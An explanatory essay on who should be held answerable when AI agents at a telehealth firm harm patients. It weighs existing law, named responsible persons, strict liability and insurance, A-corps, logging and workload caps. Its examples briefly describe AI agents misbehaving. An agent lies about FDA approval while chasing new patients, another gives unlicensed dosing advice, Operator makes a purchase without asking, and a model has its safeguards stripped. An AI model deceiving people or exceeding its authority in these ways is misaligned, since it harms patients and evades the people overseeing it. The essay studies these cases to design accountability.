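The founder would pay $240,000 a month in every row. She could give each patient six minutes without raising the fee if she found ten more clinicians and all 15 accepted $100 an hour. That might be hard, because another telehealth firm could offer them $300 an hour for faster work.

Giving reviewers more time would not prevent all their errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts with AI advice estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The rate was much the same with and without time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

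### The moral crumple zone

If a reviewer is likely to miss errors, it matters who takes the blame for them. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system she barely controls fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left crews with less practice at flying by hand.

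The clinician in incident C only partly fits this description, because she could have opened the questionnaire. But the founder set her pace and wrote the agent's instructions, so the clinician can be at fault and still receive more than her share of the blame.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest, and decided whether he was liable. The researchers varied what the participants learned about AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had detected the abnormality, but less so if they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Penn State's *How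 AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that they were more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had agreed.

A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected participants' verdicts. In the case they considered, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer.

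These results suggest that jurors might be fairly lenient with the clinician in incident C, because the agent missed the mother's cancer too. If the founder changed the system to flag every possible exclusion, patients would be safer overall. But if a clinician then dismissed a correct warning after a morning of false ones, jurors would probably judge her more harshly. Her lawyer would want them to know how many of the warnings were false.

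The experiments support only part of Elish's argument. They show that AI can increase the blame a clinician receives, but not that it reduces the blame on the AI's developer or the firm, because participants judged only the radiologist. Participants also read short descriptions of a case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together.

### Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of these algorithms. In a 2022 article, he argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight can therefore do harm. It gives officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm, because a human will supposedly catch its errors, and it shifts responsibility from those who chose the algorithm to those who oversee it. He proposes requiring agencies to justify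 using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

The example firm has no such evidence. Its founder could truthfully tell a regulator that a licensed clinician approves every prescription, but not know whether the clinicians catch 90% of hidden exclusions or 30%. Green's critique is weaker against tested review, since review of dictated notes removed most of the serious errors. Defenders of human review have several ways to test or improve it.

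The simplest safeguard is a minimum time before the software accepts a decision. This would have prevented Walji's 20-second approvals. But a clinician can read something else while she waits, and the results in *Stuck on Suggestions* give little reason to expect that she would defer to the AI less often.

The firm could also test clinicians by adding invented patients with hidden exclusions to their queues, much as airport security projects images of fake weapons onto X-rays of bags. If each clinician got 20 invented patients a month, one who catches 90% of errors would catch about 18, and one who catches 30% would catch about six. At two minutes per patient, each clinician would spend 40 minutes a month on the test. The test works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, and a founder who wanted a flattering score could make them easy to catch.

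Random audits can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. A second clinician would recheck a sample of approved requests against the full questionnaires and, where possible, medical records. Under the assumptions above, an auditor who caught everything would find about three missed exclusions in a sample of 200 at the 30% catch rate and probably none at the 90% rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000, the auditor would find about 14 at the 30% rate and two at the 90% rate. The larger sample would give much better evidence but take five times as long to check.

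None of these measures gives the clinician more control, which was Elish's concern. She can refuse one patient, but if she discovers that the agent is dropping family histories, she cannot stop it from doing so for everyone else. The founder could let any clinician suspend the summaries, and all five would then have to read full questionnaires until somebody fixed the fault. They would soon fall behind, because the firm receives 1,200 requests every working day and they have only two minutes for each. A contractor who can lose her work without notice may hesitate to cause that delay unless her contract protects her.

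## Proposals for keeping a person answerable

A founder could adopt better safeguards for her reviewers voluntarily, but they cost money or slow sales, so a competitor without them would have an advantage. Most reformers would therefore use the law. They disagree about whether it should target the founder, a named officer, the company, the AI agent or the clinicians.

### Enforcing the law that exists

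Opponents of new liability rules argue that the law can already reach the founder. Prosecutors can charge her under the Park doctrine, the FTC can sue her personally, a medical board can seek an injunction, and patients can sue for negligence. These opponents say agencies need more investigators rather than new statutes. States are already using general laws against AI companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, which alleges inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety.

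*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to help courts apply the existing rules. Courts would treat an AI system's goal as evidence of the intent of the people behind it, its ability to predict consequences as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of their care. In incident A, a court would note that the founder's agent was pursuing as many new patients as the budget allowed and that nothing checked its claims about FDA approval. These facts are useful evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of intent, because pursuing a goal can lead an agent to tell a lie that its owner never considered.

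That weakness is the main problem with relying on existing law. Where a claim depends on knowledge, a founder who reads little is safer from liability than one who reads a lot. Negligence and the Park misdemeanour do not require knowledge, so they cover incidents A and B, but someone still has to discover the violation and decide that it is worth bringing a case.

A Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, plans a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, says the bill targets people who use AI to commit crimes. Those people already have the intent that most offences require. The founder in incident A may lack that intent, and declaring that her agent is not a person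 would not change that.

### A named person with statutory duties

British banks have had to divide responsibility for their business among named senior managers since 2016, and most other financial firms have since 2019. A regulator approves each manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can impose an unlimited fine on the manager or ban him from the industry, but it must prove that he did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in his position. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, but nobody appears to have been convicted of it.

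The case closest to the founder's position is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready, and in 2023 the regulator fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check. A founder who trusts a vendor's assurances about an agent without checking them would be making a similar mistake.

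Evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms that answered a survey said it had improved individuals' conduct, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. There have been few penalties, which could mean that managers take more care or that cases are hard to prove.

The European Union requires companies that make medical devices to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance" with a relevant degree and a year's experience, or four years' experience without the degree. This person must ensure that someone checks devices before release, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors products after sale and reports serious incidents. A small company may use an outside expert. The regulation protects the responsible person from retaliation, but it sets no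 personal penalty and doesn't expressly give that person the power to stop a sale. No well-known study measures whether the role has made devices safer.

A founder could satisfy either system on paper by appointing someone like the contract nurse, who is responsible for patient safety but cannot switch off the agents. Supporters reply that the statute can make the appointment invalid unless the person has that power, and can also keep the founder responsible. Britain's regime allows one person to hold several senior roles, so a sole founder could be the named person. The requirement for approval would then matter more than the requirement to name someone. Gallagher opened MEDVi without asking anyone to assess his fitness to run it. A regulator that had to approve founders could make that assessment, and could also stop a banned founder from starting again.

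### Strict liability, insurance and capital

Under strict liability, the man in incident B would have to prove that the agent's message injured him but not that the firm was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) gives an example of why carelessness may be the wrong test. OpenAI designed an early agent, Operator, to ask before making a purchase, but Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without asking. An agent can cause harm even when its maker has taken precautions, and under a negligence rule the victim may then bear the loss.

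Strict liability does little if the company has few assets. A company with $100,000 can lose only $100,000 over a $1 million injury, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Requiring companies to hold capital or insurance addresses this. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one request in 20,000 led to a serious injury that cost $500,000. The example firm would cause about 14 such injuries a year, and an insurer would need roughly $7.2 million in annual premiums to cover them, or $25 per request. If showing clinicians every exclusion in the patient's own words halved the injuries, it would save the founder $3.6 million a year. A premium could therefore make safety part of the firm's everyday business decisions.

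Compulsory insurance has precedents. Colorado requires physicians to carry malpractice insurance of at least $1 million per claim, but has no such rule for the storefront that sends them patients. Under Britain's 2018 law on self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer.

Insurers may refuse to sell the cover, as US insurers' new exclusions for generative AI suggest. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would obstruct the use of agents if businesses had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Arguably, a firm whose risk nobody will insure should not be passing it to patients. That argument is persuasive for an agent that gives dosing advice but less so for one that schedules appointments, so an insurance mandate should probably depend on the task.

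Insurance also reduces the founder's own loss, because she pays only the premium and the insurer compensates the patient. The law could require her to pay the first part of each claim from her own money.

Slabe proposes a crime of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, with a defence for companies that prove they took reasonable precautions. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or reform its safeguards. He would leave strict liability to civil law because convicting a company that had taken every precaution would weaken the meaning of a conviction. He bases the crime on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies to large organisations, defined as those that exceed two of three thresholds for turnover, assets and staff. A firm with two employees and MEDVi's revenue could therefore qualify. But Slabe aims his own offence at companies that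 both develop and deploy a system, so it would not cover a founder who rents someone else's model.

Haykel also describes two ways to move away from liability. Companies could receive immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, or victims could claim from a no-fault fund, as Americans injured by certain vaccines do. A fund might pay the man in incident B within months, but neither approach would require the founder to explain herself to him.

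### A legal entity for the AI agent

Software may already be able to run a company. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) defends Bayern's earlier argument that the statutes on limited liability companies let software make contracts and own property through a company. A person forms the company, signs an operating agreement that binds it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving it with no human members. If a state requires members, Bayern argues, the company could have thousands who can act only unanimously, which would leave them with no real power. One permissive state would be enough, because states generally accept the internal rules of companies formed elsewhere.

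Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thinks an AI agent probably could not start such a company there because the state's rules contain various "human touches", according to Government Technology. Her view may not conflict with Bayern's, since his method begins with a human who later steps away. No court appears to have tested that method.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company that keeps a human attached. An "A-corp" would work like this:

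1. Identified humans own the company, and a public register records their ownership.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a cryptographic key, which works like an unforgeable signature.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100.
4. Banks, suppliers and customers check each permission against the register before dealing with the agent.
5. Every action leaves a signed record that investigators can trace to the company and its owner.

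An A-corp could sue, be sued and own property. It could not escape liability by claiming that one of its agents had exceeded its authority. Eventually the law would require agents that act in public to work through A-corps, perhaps starting with fields such as finance and healthcare. The proposed reform is meant to prevent companies with no human behind them, which existing statutes could allow, according to Bayern.

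Arbel and colleagues want to deter the AI agents themselves as well as make the owner traceable. They expect AI managers to protect the company's assets because they need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the threat of damages could deter them. The agents would not have to feel anything, only behave as if losing resources mattered. However, a human owner might take all the assets out as dividends and close the company, a problem Arbel and colleagues partly concede in a footnote. If a founder emptied her A-corp every month, damages would do little to deter its agents or compensate its victims.

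They would also give owners limited liability, partly to encourage adoption and partly because punishing an owner deters nothing when she could not have prevented the harm. They would still let courts hold her liable for her own negligence, for wrongful instructions or for underfunding the company, and they are open to more owner liability if experience shows a need. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar compromise in Roman law. A master was fully liable for a deal that his slave made on his orders, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund he had let the slave manage.

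Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, would allow AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms, on conditions that include federal registration, capital and rules for removing them. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends placing the AI's company under a holding company through which humans remain ultimately liable. When nobody can trace an agent's owner, Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would give ownership to whoever first takes control of the agent, with bounties where taking control is not worth the cost.

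Delaware has gone furthest towards legislation. In 2025 its legislature passed a resolution that led the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) to start work on a supervised test of AI agents in corporate governance. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent in charge of its daily affairs. Its sponsors argued in a commentary for Fortune (2026) that the AIC would make an agent's conduct traceable and give victims a defined party to claim damages from. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the commentary's writers had a conflict of interest, because Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and the other writer was the chief executive of Norm Ai, the company leading the work with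 industry.

### Agents that refuse, and records that survive

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build agents that refuse to break the law for their users. Kolt treats this as part of legal alignment, a wider field that aims to make AI systems follow legal rules and respect the values behind them. In incident B, such an agent would recognise that advising a higher dose may be unlicensed medical practice and pass the question to a clinician. This would prevent the harm, whereas a lawsuit could only respond to it afterwards.

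This proposal depends on the founder using an agent that refuses. Arbel and colleagues cite an openly available OpenAI model from which volunteers removed most of the safeguards, and a founder could run something similar herself. A legal mandate would therefore have to cover the businesses that deploy agents as well as the developers. Even a well-designed agent would struggle with unsettled legal questions, such as whether MEDVi's phrase about active ingredients was misleading. An agent that refused only clear crimes would have published the phrase, and making it refuse every doubtful instruction would leave it of little use.

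Keeping records is a less ambitious safeguard. To be useful in court, the records would have to show each version of the founder's instructions, the model in use, every message to a patient, and which alerts and reports she opened. They would also have to be outside her control, because she could tell the agents to delete them. An outside company could hold the records for a fixed period.

Blycha and colleagues combine records with a check before the agent acts. The founder would register each agent to an identified person, with machine-readable rules attached. When the support agent was about to recommend a dose, separate software would compare the message with a rule that only a clinician may change doses, block the message if it broke the rule, and record the decision. The design also includes a way to revoke an agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the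 open questions.

The logs would contain thousands of patients' medical questions, creating a privacy risk. Encrypting them and requiring a court order for access would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### Limits on workload and on how small a firm may be

Federal law already limits how fast some health workers may approve results. In the 1980s, newspapers reported that laboratories were paying technicians by the slide to examine Pap smears, and that technicians were missing cancers because they hurried. Congress responded in 1988. A technician may now examine no more than 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, and a supervisor can set a lower limit for an individual technician.

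The same limit would allow the example firm's clinicians 4.8 minutes per request instead of two. Each could decide 2,000 requests a month, so the firm would need 12 clinicians instead of five. At $10 per request, each would earn $125 an hour. The limit would also remove the competitive pressure on a careful founder, because her rivals could not offer clinicians more money for faster work.

A cap, like a minimum review time, does not make anyone read what they approve. Evidence from hospital staffing rules supports caps only indirectly, because nurses do far more than approve documents. McHugh and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2021 that patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by about a tenth in Queensland hospitals that had to meet minimum nurse numbers, but did not fall in comparison hospitals. For prescribers, a cap would work best with planted errors or audits that test whether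 they use the extra time to review.

Legislators could also require firms to have a minimum number of people. EU law requires at least two people to direct a bank. A similar rule for telehealth would restore some of what employees provide, because the second person would see the complaints and could testify about them later. But Gallagher's second employee is his brother, whose job includes filtering his messages, so the rule would need to give the second person a salary, independence and access to the records.

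A law can require human review without limiting the reviewer's workload. California's SB 947, which the legislature passed in 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says that if employers relied mainly on such a system, a human would have to corroborate its output. A manager who corroborated 240 dismissals a day would face the same problem as the example firm's clinicians.

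### Scores on the four-part test

The table scores each proposal on its own, as applied to the example firm. "Yes" means the proposal would largely secure that part of meaningful accountability for the person it targets.

| Proposal | Identity | Power | Information | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Named person | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
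| Strict liability and insurance | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| A-corp | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Law-following agents and records | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Workload and staffing limits | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The threat of a negligence suit gives a founder a reason to monitor her agents, so supporters of enforcement would dispute the "no" for information. But the FTC's knowledge test and the felony provisions give her a reason not to monitor them, and she can't tell in advance which of these rules will apply to her.

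The named-person proposal is rated "partly" for power, assuming the founder is allowed to appoint someone else. The rating would be "yes" if the law required her to hold the post herself or to give the holder a switch that stops every agent. The "yes" for consequence applies only if the law copies Britain's sanctions, because the EU's device rules have no personal penalty.

An A-corp scores "partly" for consequence because the owner can lose her investment, though it may be small. Courts would still hold her liable for her own negligence, as Arbel and colleagues could fairly point out, but that liability already exists today, and an A-corp would only make her easier to find.

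Records score lower than might be expected because they do not make the founder read anything before an injury, though they give a court excellent information afterward. A duty to review a weekly sample would change that score to "yes". Workload limits receive "partly" for power because the clinician still could not correct the agent.

### Where the proposals conflict

Putting the agent in a separate entity could protect the founder from the other proposals. Suppose she moves the support agent into an A-corp with $50,000 in assets, and her storefront hires it. A jury awards the man in incident B $400,000. Under the tool theory, the agent's message would have counted as the storefront's own statement. Now the storefront can argue that the A-corp is an independent contractor, and that a business ordinarily isn't liable for a contractor's negligence. If that argument succeeds, the man collects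 $50,000 from the A-corp and needs another legal route to the remaining $350,000.

The same structure could help him if the court treated the A-corp as the storefront's agent. Vicarious liability currently fails because no legal person gave the advice, but an A-corp would be a legal person. The outcome might then depend on a contract the founder wrote. Legislators could avoid this by making any business that deploys an A-corp liable for the A-corp's actions and requiring enough capital or insurance to cover likely injuries.

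Keeping records can also put a company's limited liability at risk. In a commentary on Delaware's plan, The Innovation Attorney asks whether the company's activity log will become the evidence that destroys its liability shield. An injured patient would want the log for that reason. But *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies submit to regulators under the draft. Patients could still demand documents in a lawsuit, but journalists would find it harder to spot a pattern of harm before anyone sued.

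Naming the founder as the responsible person could conflict with California's ban on lay control of medicine. If the law required her to supervise the intake agent's clinical summaries, she would be controlling work reserved for physicians. She could instead be responsible for advertising and for keeping the agents within limits, while a physician with the power to stop the agents was responsible for their medical content.

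One state's laws could also undermine another's. Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to AI by statute, but this might not keep out a Delaware AIC, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI managing it.

### What has become law

By December 2026, lawmakers had mostly clarified existing rules or regulated related fields. No US statute appears to require a telehealth storefront to name a responsible person, insure its AI agents or limit how many of their outputs a clinician may approve.

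| Proposal | Already law | Bills and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law | California's AB 316; Idaho's and Utah's statutes against AI personhood | Camuel's planned Kentucky bill |
| Named person | British finance; EU medical devices | None known for telehealth storefronts |
| Strict liability and insurance | Malpractice cover for physicians in some states; EU liability for defective software, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | None known for businesses that deploy agents |
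| Legal entity | Wyoming's and Tennessee's laws on organisations governed by algorithms | Delaware's AIC, not yet introduced on 19 November |
| Law-following agents and records | EU rules on logs for high-risk AI, adopted but not yet applicable | None known that would require agents to refuse unlawful orders |
| Workload and staffing limits | The federal limit on Pap smears | California's SB 947, on human review only, awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September |

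The European Parliament came closest to combining strict liability with insurance. In 2020 it proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and to pay for harm regardless of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission instead proposed a weaker directive to help victims prove fault, and withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new rules on defective software apply mainly to the companies that make it, so they usually wouldn't cover a founder who only deploys an agent.
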